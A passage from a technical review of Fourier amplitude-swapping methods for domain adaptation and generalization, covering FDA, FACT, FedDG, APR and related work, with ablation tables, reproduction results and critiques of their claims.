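Besides lending their amplitudes, the target images take part in training directly. The network has no labels for them, but it can learn to make confident predictions on them. Yang and Soatto measure confidence by entropy, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. They add a penalty for each target image:

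penalty = (entropy² + 0.001²)^η, with η = 2

The penalty is close to the fourth power of the entropy, so doubling the entropy makes it about 16 times larger. It therefore has a strong effect on training where the network's predictions are uncertain and almost none where they are nearly certain. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss on the swapped source images plus 0.005 times this penalty. The penalty is based on the idea that a good boundary between classes should run through regions with little data, where few images produce uncertain predictions.

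Yang and Soatto then train three networks separately, with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, and average their predicted probabilities. The networks have nearly the same overall score but are best at different classes, which is when averaging helps most.

The averaged predictions also serve as provisional labels, or pseudo-labels, for the target images. For each class, the method accepts predictions that are among the most confident 66% or have a confidence above 0.9. All three networks then train again on the swapped source images and the pseudo-labelled target images, and the cycle runs a second time. A network that trains on its own pseudo-labels tends to reinforce its mistakes, and the averaging is meant to reduce this.

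### What the swap contributes

The final system scored 50.45 on GTA5 to Cityscapes, the best result at the time, but the swap accounts for only part of that score. *Reproducibility of "FDA"* (2021), by Issar, Mali and colleagues, provides a second set of figures from networks retrained with the original code. All figures below come from DeepLabV2, a segmentation network built on ResNet-101.

| Stage | Published mIoU | Reproduced, final checkpoint | Reproduced, best checkpoint |
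|---|---|---|---|
| Swap alone, β = 0.09 | 44.64 | 42.62 | 42.62 |
| With entropy penalty, β = 0.09 | 45.01 | 41.35 | 42.84 |
| Average of three networks | 46.77 | 44.41 | 45.89 |
| Average after one round of pseudo-labels | 48.14 | 45.38 | 47.97 |
| Average after two rounds | 50.45 | 46.14 | 47.42 |

The natural comparison for the swap alone is CyCADA, an earlier method that trains one network to translate source images into the target style and another to tell the two domains apart. CyCADA scored 42.7 mIoU. Yang and Soatto describe FDA as 4.54% better, a relative improvement equal to 1.94 points. In the reproduction, the swap alone scored 42.62, so the advantage disappeared. Matching CyCADA without training a translation network is still a good result for an operation that needs so little compute, but the claim that FDA beats CyCADA depends on the original run.

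Neither paper gives the same network's score without adaptation. Wang, Shen and colleagues list 38.6 for this architecture, which suggests that the swap adds roughly 4 to 6 points, although their training set-up may differ.

The entropy penalty added 0.37 points in the original. In the reproduction it lowered the score at the final checkpoint and added 0.22 points at the best one. Wang, Shen and colleagues repeated their own experiments on this task with three random seeds and typically found standard deviations of 0.5 points or more, so these results are consistent with the penalty having no effect.

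The evidence is better for averaging the three networks' predictions, which scored 1.76 points above the best single network in the original paper and 1.70 points above it in the reproduction. Averaging also improved the pseudo-labels. The β = 0.09 network scored 46.71 when trained on the averaged pseudo-labels and 45.42 when trained on its own. The difference was larger in the reproduction, where the scores were 45.03 and 41.82.

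The reproduced final score was below the 48.5 of BDL, the strongest earlier method. The published score of 50.45 beat BDL, but the best single network in that last round scored 48.77, so most of the published lead came from averaging three networks at test time.

Issar and colleagues suggest that random cropping and interrupted training runs explain part of the shortfall. In their class-by-class comparison, which uses the 47.97 result, the train class alone accounts for more than a third of the 2.48-point difference, scoring 0.12 against the original 16.87. The best-checkpoint figures also need care, because choosing a checkpoint by its mIoU on the target requires target labels, which unsupervised adaptation is supposed to do without.

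The reproduction confirmed that larger windows cause artefacts, but its evidence that β hardly matters is weaker than its summary suggests. The three networks differed by 0.41 points in the original but by 1.73 in the reproduction, or 2.57 at the best checkpoints. Yang and Soatto also found that the largest window was best at first and the smallest was best after two rounds of pseudo-labels, whereas in the reproduction the smallest was best at both stages.

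Issar and colleagues could not test the SYNTHIA results because the classes did not match at first, and they then ran out of time and computing power. In the published results, the complete system scored 52.5 against BDL's 51.4 over 13 classes with the ResNet-based network, and 40.5 against BDL's 39.0 over 16 classes with VGG16, an older network. Those results include no separate score for the swap.

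The overall SYNTHIA scores also obscure a large trade-off between classes. With the ResNet-based network, FDA did much better than BDL on motorcycles, signs and cars, but scored 61.7 on vegetation against BDL's 79.2. FDA also scored lower on vegetation in the other three published comparisons, but only by 1.6 to 3.3 points. People and networks probably identify foliage mainly by its texture, so swapping the amplitude may have removed useful information, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

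### Enlarging the window during training

FDA keeps β fixed. *Curriculum-Based Augmented Fourier Domain Adaptation for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (Wang, Islam and colleagues, 2023) starts β at zero and increases it during training, so that the network first learns from nearly unaltered source images. In the linear version, β grows in equal steps to its maximum over a chosen fraction of training and then stays there. An exponential version changes β at an uneven rate. The full method, Curri-AFDA, also applies a chain of ordinary augmentations in the style of AugMix.

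They tested it on retinal photographs and microscope images of cell nuclei, each time adapting to one target dataset and also testing on datasets not used in training. The scores below are Dice coefficients (twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas), averaged over the test datasets.

| Method | Retina, UNet | Retina, Swin-UNet | Nuclei, UNet | Nuclei, Swin-UNet |
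|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.17 | 77.93 | 11.44 | 22.34 |
| FDA | 80.59 | 75.57 | 42.95 | 47.75 |
| Curri-AFDA, linear | 82.20 | 82.08 | 46.16 | 51.83 |
| Curri-AFDA, exponential | 82.37 | 80.12 | 51.45 | 53.40 |

FDA did worse than no adaptation in only one case, on retinas with Swin-UNet, which is a transformer, whereas UNet is a convolutional network. This case shows a risk of adapting to a single target. The score on the target rose from 76.89 to 77.89, but the score on one of the unseen datasets fell from 84.33 to 70.98.

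Part of Curri-AFDA's gain comes from the extra augmentations. In separate tests, the growing window helped without them, while shrinking or randomly varying the window worked less well. But the benefit depends heavily on the schedule. For nuclei with UNet, Wang, Islam and colleagues tried eight durations for each version. Ten of the 16 results on the target dataset were below plain FDA's 44.19, as were both versions' averages (42.84 and 44.09). The table shows each version's results at its best duration.

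The best maximum β also varied, from 0.006 for retinas to 1 for nuclei. On a retina image of 384 by 384 pixels, 0.006 covers 5 by 5 coefficients. For nuclei, the method blended the entire amplitude spectrum, with a weight of 0.7 on the target. A setting that suits street scenes therefore can't be relied on for other kinds of image.

### Changing amplitude inside the network

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, which have Fourier transforms just as images do. In *Amplitude Spectrum Transformation for Open Compound Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation*, Kundu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) exchange amplitudes between feature maps instead of between images. Their target is a mixture of rainy, snowy and cloudy driving scenes that are not labeled by weather, and they also test on overcast scenes absent from training.

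They first measured how easily a classifier could identify an image's domain from a layer's features. The domains were the original game images and restyled, frosted and cartoon-like versions of them. The domain was easier to identify from deeper layers, and easier still from a compressed code of the amplitude spectrum.

The Amplitude Spectrum Transformation (AST) uses a small network to compress the amplitude spectrum of each feature map into a code of 64 numbers and rebuild the spectrum from it, leaving the phase unchanged. At one deep layer, AST gives a source image the amplitude code of a target image, and vice versa. At a later layer, it replaces every image's code with the same average code to remove the remaining style. The segmentation network then trains on the source labels and on pseudo-labels for the target.

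With GTA5 as the source, the average mIoU over the four weather conditions rose from 26.4 without adaptation to 35.7, compared with 32.3 for the best earlier method. The gain depended partly on the choice of donor. Pairing images at random, as FDA does, gave 31.6, while pairing each target image with the source image whose code differed most gave 35.7. No test used pseudo-labels without AST, so the results do not show how much of the total gain came from the pseudo-labels.

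Applying AST at early layers reduced accuracy. Kundu and colleagues infer that the amplitude at those layers also contains information about the objects. They also found that the phase still carries domain information after the exchange. Both findings are evidence against the clean division between content and style that AST relies on.

*A Fourier Transform Framework for Domain Adaptation* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies FDA's original window formula to features for image classification. It adds a loss that keeps the correlations among the altered features close to those of the source, because the swap could otherwise shift the features too far. The paper's related work includes Robust Domain Adaptation, which perturbs frequency components adversarially instead of swapping them.

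### FDA in recent work

Newer methods score far higher than FDA on street scenes. Wang, Shen and colleagues reached 60.4 on GTA5 to Cityscapes with the same architecture that gave FDA 50.45. *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025) reports 77.5 using transformers and more elaborate self-training. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) adds 1.3 to 1.4 points to already strong systems by using two large pretrained vision models, one to find usable regions in the target images and the other to build stable descriptions of each class.

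The swap adds little to a strong system if it is used only to generate training images. Wang, Shen and colleagues added it to DAFormer, a transformer-based method that already trains on pseudo-labelled target images, and the score rose from 68.3 to 68.8, which is within the variation between runs. Random colour changes gave 68.1, blurring 68.4 and CyCADA's translation 68.2. DAFormer probably learns the target's appearance from the target images, which would reduce the benefit of the swap.

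FDA helped more when it was used to make matched pairs. A swapped image has the same labels as its original, so a loss can train the network to give a swapped car nearly the same features as an ordinary source car. This raised the score to 70.0. The same loss gave 69.0 with colour changes instead of FDA and 69.5 with blurring, so most of the benefit does not require an accurate imitation of the target.

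FDA is also still used as a baseline and as a component. ShadowTransfer and *GTPBD* (2025), a dataset of terraced farmland, both include it as a baseline. *FAN-LoRA* (2026) calls it a classical method and applies its own frequency processing inside a small add-on to a large medical model. *Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Semantic Segmentation for Pulmonary Embolism Detection* (2026) can restyle lung scans with either FDA's amplitude swap or histogram matching, a much older technique that adjusts one image's brightness values to follow the distribution of another's.

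Some medical methods reverse the direction and make target images look like the source. *DDS-UDA* (2026), which outlines the optic disc and cup in retinal photographs, combines the target's amplitude with an average over a batch of source images, so that noise in any one source image has less influence. *FVP* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is meant for hospitals that cannot modify an approved model or obtain its training data. It learns one low-frequency pattern and adds it to every target image before the image enters the model. Segmentation improved when the pattern could change phase as well as amplitude.

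*Label-Preserving Fourier Domain Adaptation with Generative-AI and Real Style Donors* (2026) examined whether the choice of donor matters for heart-valve scans. All four versions of FDA placed the valve's boundary more accurately than training on the real scans alone, but did not consistently improve the overlap with the true region. Longer training without FDA also improved the boundary at the expense of overlap, so training length may explain part of the gain. Using donors generated by ChatGPT instead of real training images did not significantly change overlap or boundary error. With either kind of donor, FDA could vary the appearance of the scans but could not add valve shapes or diseases missing from the training set.

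## Mixing amplitude spectra for unseen domains

When no images of the target domain are available, the donors have to come from the training images. FACT, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses donors from the training images and combines amplitude mix with a consistency loss.

### Amplitude mix as a blend of two images

Take a content image x with amplitude A and phase P. FACT picks a donor at random from all the source domains, with amplitude A′, and computes

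new amplitude = (1 − λ)A + λA′, with λ drawn uniformly from 0 to η

η sets the maximum mixing strength. The method mixes every frequency, whereas FDA changes only a small window of low frequencies. Xu and colleagues argue that swapping only the low-frequency amplitudes lets the network overfit to the remaining ones, while swapping the whole spectrum every time may be too aggressive.

In the four-sample example, the mixed signal was an average of the original and its fully swapped version. The same holds for any image. Write F⁻¹ for the inverse transform and x_swap for the content image after a full amplitude swap. Then

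x_mix = F⁻¹[ ((1 − λ)A + λA′) · e^(iP) ]

= (1 − λ) · F⁻¹[ A · e^(iP) ] + λ · F⁻¹[ A′ · e^(iP) ]

= (1 − λ) · x + λ · x_swap

Any ripples and shadows in the swapped version therefore appear at λ times their full contrast, or a fifth of it at λ = 0.2. With η = 1, λ averages 0.5, so the average training image is half original and half swapped. A program can also compute one full swap and then make any number of intermediate versions without another Fourier transform.

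The identity also shows how amplitude mix differs from MixUp, the older augmentation that inspired it. MixUp averages two different images and their labels, so the objects from both images are visible in the result. In amplitude mix, both averaged images have the content image's phase, which justifies keeping that image's label.

Clipping the swapped version before blending breaks the equality. For example, if a pixel is 200 in the original and 300 in the swapped version, the blend at λ = 0.5 is 250, which needs no clipping. Clipping the swapped value to 255 first would give 227.5.

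### The two-way consistency loss

A network can label an image and its altered copy correctly but assign different probabilities to the other classes. For example, it might give "giraffe" a higher probability than "house" for an image of a horse, and the reverse for the copy. FACT's consistency loss penalises such differences.

It uses two copies of the network. The student learns in the ordinary way. The teacher gets no gradient updates, and its weights follow the student's:

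teacher weights = m · teacher weights + (1 − m) · student weights, with m = 0.9995

Each step moves the teacher 0.05% of the way to the student, so the teacher is roughly an average of the student over its last 2,000 steps. Its predictions fluctuate less than the student's, which makes them better targets.

The loss penalizes differences between the student's prediction for the altered image and the teacher's for the original, and between the student's prediction for the original and the teacher's for the altered image. It measures these differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. FACT divides the class scores by a temperature of 10 before converting them to probabilities. If two classes score 10 and 0, their probabilities would be almost 100% and 0% without the division, but with it they are 73% and 27%. This gives the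 less likely classes more influence on the loss.

The total loss is

classification loss on the original + classification loss on the altered image + β · (the two mismatches)

The weight β is 2 on PACS and on a set of digit images, and 200 on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects.

### What each part adds

Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately on PACS with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Each column below gives the accuracy on a held-out domain, averaged over three runs.

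| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.63 | 76.77 | 95.85 | 69.50 | 79.94 |
| Low-frequency swap | 82.00 | 76.19 | 93.89 | 77.27 | 82.34 |
| Full swap | 83.50 | 76.07 | 94.49 | 77.13 | 82.80 |
| Amplitude mix | 83.90 | 76.95 | 95.55 | 77.36 | 83.44 |
| Consistency loss, no Fourier mixing | 82.68 | 78.06 | 95.35 | 74.76 | 82.71 |
| FACT | 85.37 | 78.38 | 95.15 | 79.15 | 84.51 |

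Amplitude mix alone adds 3.50 points to the average, nearly all of it from art paintings and sketches, while cartoons hardly change. The consistency loss alone adds 2.77 points, even though the two copies it compares then differ only in random cropping, flipping and colour changes. The two gains overlap, so adding Fourier mixing to the consistency loss contributes only another 1.80 points. More than half of FACT's total improvement of 4.57 points is therefore available without any Fourier transform.

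The ranking of the three Fourier versions is less certain. Amplitude mix beats the full swap by 0.64 points, but the full swap's sketch score had a standard deviation of 2.19 points across runs. The lead grows to 1.12 points when both versions include the consistency loss. The smaller design choices also each matter little. Using the student's own predictions instead of the teacher's gives 83.71, and comparing predictions in only one direction gives 83.67 or 83.84.

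FACT improves accuracy on the other domains but lowers it on photos, by 0.70 points with ResNet-18 and 0.89 with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50's average over the four domains rises from 84.08 to 88.15. These drops fit the conjecture of Xu and colleagues that photos require some amplitude information. So do their tests of the mixing strength η, where raising it from 0.2 to 1 with the consistency loss on lowers photo accuracy from 96.33 to 95.15 and raises sketch accuracy from 75.10 to 79.15. However, the older and weaker AlexNet gained about two points on photos.

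Digits-DG combines four sets of digit images that differ in font, background and image quality. FACT scored 81.5 on it, compared with 73.7 for the baseline and 78.1 for the best earlier method. The largest gains over the baseline were on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers (from 61.7 to 72.4), and on a set of synthetic digits (from 78.6 to 90.3). Xu and colleagues took the baseline from an earlier paper and did not test FACT's components separately on this benchmark, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from amplitude mix.

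The gains were much smaller on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of objects shown as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The baseline scored 64.72, amplitude mix alone 65.19, the consistency loss alone 65.81 and FACT 66.56. These results are for a gentle mix with η = 0.2. Raising η to 1, the best value on PACS, lowered FACT to 64.56, slightly below the baseline.

Given that sensitivity, it matters how η was chosen. FACT selects each trained network using only source images, but the published values of η, β, the temperature and the teacher's momentum are all the ones with the highest accuracy on held-out domains in the paper's comparisons. If those comparisons guided the choice, the supposedly unseen domains had some influence on the method.

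### Whether the donor matters

In FACT on PACS, donors from other domains worked no better than donors from the content image's own domain. Donors from the same domain gave 84.31, donors from other domains 84.17 and donors from any domain 84.51. This does not fit the usual explanation that amplitude mix shows the network the content of one domain in the style of another, since donors from other domains should then work better.

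Random noise did nearly as well as a donor. In a version called amplitude jitter, Xu and colleagues multiplied each amplitude by 1 + n, where n is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a spread of σ. Without the consistency loss, jitter with σ = 0.7 scored 83.40, against 83.44 for amplitude mix. (If σ is the standard deviation, about 8% of the multipliers at this setting are negative. A negative multiplier turns a wave's phase by 180 degrees, so this version also changes some of the phases.)

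Although the averages are equal, jitter did better on sketches (80.22 against 77.36) and amplitude mix did better on art paintings (83.90 against 80.71). Real donor images seem to help with paintings, which have their own colours and textures, while sketches benefit from almost any change to the amplitude. With the consistency loss, the best jitter setting averaged 84.03, half a point below amplitude mix.

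Two harsher versions did worse. Taking each amplitude at random from either the content image or the donor gave 82.43. Using phase-only copies as the altered images gave 82.07, perhaps because they look so unlike the ImageNet photographs used to pretrain the network.

### The Taylor-expansion argument

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why altering amplitudes should make a network rely on phase. They consider a classifier that computes features h(x) and multiplies them by weights W to get a score for each class. Let g be a random amplitude change and h̄ the average of the features over all such changes. Then Δ = Wᵀ(h̄ − h(g(x))) is the deviation of the scores from their average. A Taylor expansion around that average gives

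average loss ≈ loss at h̄ + ½ · average of ΔᵀHΔ

The first-order term vanishes because the deviations average to zero. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. For the usual classification loss, H doesn't depend on the correct label, and ΔᵀHΔ is never negative. The second term therefore penalizes scores that vary when the amplitude changes.

For a single feature in a two-class problem where the network assigns both classes equal probability, the penalty is one eighth of the squared weight times the feature's variance. With a weight of 1, a feature adds 0.5 to the loss if its variance is 4, and 0.005 if its variance is 0.04. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights on the most variable features.

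In the last step, Xu and colleagues suppose that some features come from Fourier phase and barely change under g, while others come from amplitude and change more. The weights on the amplitude features should then approach zero, so the classifier relies on the phase features.

But this step assumes the separation that the method is supposed to exploit. Most features depend on both the amplitude and phase spectra. One example is a linear filter, such as an edge detector in the first layer of a convolutional network. By the blend identity, its response to a mixed image is (1 − λ) times its response to the original plus λ times its response to the swapped version. This changes with λ unless the two responses are equal, and only a filter that always outputs zero gives equal responses for every donor. The first layer therefore contains no pure phase features. Later layers could compute some, but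 the argument doesn't show that they do.

The penalty is balanced against the first term, the ordinary loss, so a feature that varies but identifies the class well keeps some of its weight. The expansion is accurate only for small deviations, but a mix with η = 1 can alter an image drastically.

Training on altered copies of images discourages a network from using whatever the alteration changes, but this applies equally to other augmentations, such as blurring or random colour changes.

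### Amplitude shared between hospitals

Hospitals often can't pool their scans for legal and privacy reasons. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images, and a central server averages the copies. No hospital sees another's images, so ordinary amplitude mix would be limited to combining amplitude spectra from the same hospital.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FedDG*, have the hospitals share amplitude spectra instead. The spectra go into a bank that every hospital can use, while the phases stay at home. Each training image then gets one donor from every other hospital. The formula combines amplitude mix with FDA's low-frequency window M:

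new amplitude = M · [(1 − λ)A + λA′] + (1 − M) · A, with λ between 0 and 1

Training first updates the network on the local image, then tests it on the restyled copies and adjusts it so that learning from one style also helps with the others. An additional loss keeps the features at the edge of an organ distinct from those of the background just outside it.

The tests held out one hospital or data source at a time. Compared with ordinary federated training, the average Dice score rose from 85.01 to 87.03 on retinal photographs and from 85.57 to 87.39 on prostate scans. Removing either the amplitude step or the special training scheme lowered accuracy. In a further test on the optic disc, every fixed λ above zero did better than no transfer, and drawing λ from the full range did best, though all the settings were within about 1.5 Dice points of each other.

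Liu and colleagues consider the bank safe because nobody can reconstruct an image from its amplitude alone, but this is too strong as a general claim, since Hayes and colleagues found conditions under which a signal can be recovered from its amplitude. Even without reconstruction, a spectrum can identify a scan, because anyone with a copy of the scan could compute its amplitude and check whether it is in the bank.

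The method also shares many more amplitudes than it uses. Its window setting is 0.01, so by the formula it changes 7 by 7 coefficients per channel in an image of 384 by 384 pixels. Because amplitudes come in equal pairs, only 25 of these values are distinct, while the full spectrum has 147,456 entries. Sharing only those 25 would reduce the privacy risk and the amount of data sent. *FedSA*, the method in *Federated Domain Generalization on Medical Image Segmentation via Amplitude Sampling*, addresses the same problem by having each hospital share an estimated distribution of its amplitudes, from which the other hospitals draw new donors.

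### Stored and generated amplitudes

*SemAlign* (Fernando, Kailainathan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running bank of amplitudes from earlier training images and swaps them at random into later ones. The donor image therefore doesn't have to be in the current batch, and the method needs no domain labels. SemAlign is meant for training sets with only five or ten labelled images per class, where the network also learns from its own confident predictions on unlabelled images.

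With ten labels per class on PACS, adding the augmentations raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.5%. The same step introduced phase-only images and a filter that smooths texture, so the amplitude swap's own contribution is unknown. The gain is also smaller than the finished system's standard deviation of 1.7 points over five trials. The method has a clearer advantage in computing time over an earlier one that restyles images with a neural network. An epoch took 60 seconds, compared with 98 for the earlier method and 39 for the baseline.

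*CoDG-Net* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates new amplitudes with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in steps. The model works only on the amplitude spectrum and receives the image's phase as input at every step. The method then combines the generated amplitude with the original phase. Giving the model the phase makes sense only if phase contains information about which amplitudes are plausible, which is more evidence that the two spectra are not independent.

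The test used brain tumour scans from four types of MRI. Each network trained on one type, and the table gives its average Dice score on the other three.

| Training images | Trained on T2 | Trained on T1 with contrast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 29.69 | 40.85 |
| Random brightness curves | 51.82 | 44.30 |
| Generated amplitudes | 33.35 | 44.13 |
| Brightness curves and generated amplitudes | 67.59 | 61.71 |

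The brightness curves are an older augmentation that maps each grey level to another. Generated amplitudes add 3 to 4 points on their own and 16 to 17 points when the curves are already in use. Song and colleagues infer that the diffusion model can't produce styles far from those in its training data, so the curves have to supply more varied ones first. The ablation doesn't test randomly mixed amplitudes, so it doesn't show whether a diffusion model is necessary.

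Using both augmentations also lowered the network's accuracy on T2 scans, the type it was trained on, from 84.52 to 79.33. The rest of CoDG-Net is designed to prevent this loss. It trains a second network to restore the original appearance of the altered scans and lets the two networks share what they learn.

The same paper re-tested FedDG on these scans. FedDG scored 30.37 when trained on T2, hardly better than using no generalization method, and 31.72 when trained on T1 with contrast agent, about nine points worse than using no such method. This is a harsh test because FedDG was designed for several source domains and had only one here.

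Swapping amplitudes also can't reproduce the difference in contrast between T1 and T2 MRI scans, where fluid is dark in T1 and bright in T2. Reversing an image's contrast shifts the phase of every wave except the zero-frequency term by 180 degrees, but leaves the wave's amplitude unchanged. A downward-sloping brightness curve can produce this reversal. After training on T2 scans, FedDG scored 5.82 on ordinary T1 scans, close to the untreated network's 5.02.

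### Removing weak amplitudes from the donor

A full swap of retinal photographs can leave faint shadows from the donor. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization with Fourier Transform and Soft Thresholding*, try to remove them by cleaning the donor's spectrum before mixing. They subtract a threshold T from each donor amplitude and set any negative result to zero:

cleaned amplitude = max(A′ − T, 0), with T = 5% of the largest amplitude in the channel

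This threshold removes far more coefficients than it might seem to. With non-negative pixel values, the largest amplitude is always F(0, 0), the sum of all the pixels. The squares of the other amplitudes add up to F(0, 0)² times (pixel standard deviation ÷ pixel mean)². If the standard deviation is half the mean, that total is a quarter of F(0, 0)². Each amplitude above the threshold contributes more than 1/400 of F(0, 0)² to the total, so fewer than 100 of these other amplitudes can exceed the threshold, out of 65,536 coefficients in a 256 × 256 image.

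The donor therefore contributes little beyond its broad gradations, much as in FDA. Unlike FDA, the mix also multiplies the content image's fine detail by 1 − λ, which blurs the image when λ is large. This blurring would remove shadows, along with much else in the image.

Thresholding had a tiny measured benefit in tests on four retinal datasets, each held out in turn. It raised the average Dice score from 82.80 to 82.88 for the optic cup and from 92.29 to 92.34 for the optic disc. For both structures, scores improved on two datasets and fell on the other two. Pan and colleagues call the improvement significant, but differences this small could easily come from chance. *Frequency-Based Federated Domain Generalization for Polyp Segmentation* (2024) adds thresholding to FedDG, both in this soft form and in a hard form that does not reduce the amplitudes it keeps. Neither form was consistently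 better.

### Re-tests with stronger baselines

Small differences in data splits, tuning and pretraining can produce gains as large as those in the FACT paper. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark to reduce this problem by comparing methods on several datasets under common rules. In *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Li and Hospedales (2023) ran FACT and amplitude mix on five DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50.

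| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| Amplitude mix | 84.7 | 75.9 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 42.0 | 62.7 |
| FACT | 86.4 | 76.6 | 66.6 | 45.4 | 42.6 | 63.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with amplitude mix | 88.1 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 66.8 |
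| SWAD with FACT | 88.1 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 66.8 |

PACS was the only one of the five datasets on which either method beat ordinary training. On the other four, both methods lowered accuracy. FACT's lead on PACS was 2.2 points, about half the 4.07 points that Xu and colleagues found with the same type of network. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to a slightly different split of the data.

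SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps and does not change the images. It improved the average by 2.7 points, and adding amplitude mix or FACT to it made no overall difference. Adding them gained about one point on TerraIncognita, which has photos of wild animals from automatic cameras, but lost about as much on VLCS, which combines four collections of ordinary photos. Fourier mixing added nothing to SWAD on PACS, where it had looked most useful.

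The domains in VLCS and TerraIncognita differ more in setting and camera position than in artistic style, so changing the style may not address their main difficulty. But amplitude mix also lowered accuracy on DomainNet, which includes paintings and sketches, so a large difference in style evidently does not guarantee a benefit.

The comparison has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues ran it to support a competing method, AGFA, which generates amplitudes adversarially, and they took the results for ordinary training and SWAD from earlier publications. The mixing strength may also have been unsuitable for some datasets. Amplitude mix lost 3.6 points on OfficeHome, where FACT's own tests had found strong mixing harmful. Like AGFA, *D-GAP* (2025) replaces random mixing, but with changes guided by the network's gradients.

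On VLCS, FACT's effect depends on the baseline. *Dual-stream Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2024), which uses FACT's augmentation, lists 72.48 for ordinary training with a ResNet-18 and 75.57 for FACT. In the DomainBed test, ordinary training with the larger ResNet-50 reached 77.3, and FACT lowered it to 76.6. The network and the training rules both differ, so either could explain why the gain disappeared.

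There is less evidence from networks with stronger pretraining. *FOUND* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) added amplitude mix to an object detector that uses CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. The detector was trained only on driving scenes from clear days, so every donor image also showed a clear day. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how accurately the detector finds and labels objects.

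| Training | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based detector | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 | 31.6 |
| Mix every image | 35.9 | 34.4 | 20.0 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Mix every image, with feature loss | 36.0 | 33.4 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Mix half the images, with feature loss | 39.1 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 33.6 |

The feature loss pulls the features of each class towards a shared direction. Mixing every image improved detection in rain but lowered the score in fog by 5.3 points and reduced the average score. Mixing only half the images and using the feature loss improved on the original detector in all four conditions. FACT had avoided the problem by training on each original image alongside its altered copy.

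Wang, Deng and colleagues credit the combination of occasional mixing and the feature loss. But they tested neither the feature loss without mixing nor half-mixing without the feature loss. The only direct measurement of amplitude mix in this detector is in the second row of the table, where it lowered the average by 0.7 points.

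## Recombining phase and amplitude in classifier training

Xu and colleagues built FACT for training sets that combine several domains. Chen and colleagues designed amplitude-phase recombination (APR) for ordinary image classification, where the training images have no domain labels and any image can supply the amplitude. APR always swaps the whole amplitude spectrum, so it doesn't need FACT's mixing strength or FDA's window size. The network trains on the recombined images with the usual classification loss, without a second network or a consistency loss.

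### Another image's amplitude

A network trains on small groups of images called batches. APR-P (P for "pair") makes a shuffled copy of each batch and uses it as a list of donors. For a content image x_i with label y_i and a donor x_j, it computes

APR-P(x_i, x_j) = F⁻¹[ A(x_j) · e^(iP(x_i)) ], with label y_i

where A(x) and P(x) are the amplitude and phase spectra of image x. The donor x_j becomes a content image in its turn, with its own label and someone else's amplitude. A random shuffle leaves one image in its original place on average, whatever the size of the batch, and that image comes back unchanged.

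Images are paired regardless of class, so on CIFAR-10 about nine in ten amplitude donors come from a different class. In the swapped images, amplitude therefore carries almost no information about the label, and a network using amplitude alone would do no better than chance. Amplitude mix removes less of this information because it usually keeps part of the content image's own amplitude.

### Two versions of the same image

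APR-S (S for "single") takes both spectra from one image. It applies random operations to the image twice, which gives two different versions, a and b, and then combines them:

APR-S(x) = F⁻¹[ A(b) · e^(iP(a)) ], with the label of x

Chen and colleagues take the operations from AugMix. The effects on amplitude in this table follow from the Fourier transform.

| Operation | Change to the image | Change to the amplitude spectrum |
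|---|---|---|
| Rotate | Turns it by some angle | Turns by the same angle |
| Shear | Slants it | Slants in the perpendicular direction |
| Translate | Moves it and leaves a blank strip | Changes only because of the strip and the lost pixels |
| Autocontrast | Stretches brightness to the full range | Multiplies all amplitudes except the zero-frequency one by the same number |
| Equalize | Spreads pixels evenly over the brightness levels | Changes the relative strengths of the waves |
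| Posterize | Reduces the number of brightness levels | Changes the relative strengths of the waves |
| Solarize | Inverts the brightest pixels | Changes the relative strengths of the waves |

Rotating an image changes its amplitude because amplitude records the direction of the waves, though not where anything is in the image. A house with horizontal siding has strong waves running from top to bottom, and rotating the image by 20 degrees turns those waves by 20 degrees. If APR-S takes its phase from the upright version and its amplitude from the rotated one, the waves that form the siding get strengths that belonged to other waves. For an image of plain vertical stripes, taking the amplitude from a copy turned by 90 degrees produces horizontal stripes.

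When one version of a signal is a translation of the other, the result of recombination depends on how the gap at the edge is filled. Let version a be the four-sample content signal, [4, 1, 0, 1], whose amplitudes are [6, 4, 2, 4], and let version b be the same signal moved one place to the right. If the last sample re-enters at the front, b is [1, 4, 1, 0] and has the same amplitudes as a, so combining a's phases with b's amplitudes returns a. If a zero fills the gap, b is [0, 4, 1, 0], with amplitudes of about [5, 4.12, 3, 4.12], and the same recombination gives about [4.06, 0.5, −0.06, 0.5].

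The peak is still about 4 high, although the samples beside it have halved. With the unrelated donor used earlier, the peak rose to 7 and the dip disappeared. APR-S is usually milder than APR-P because two versions of one photograph have similar amplitudes. In the examples in Chen and colleagues' paper, APR-S images stay closer to the originals.

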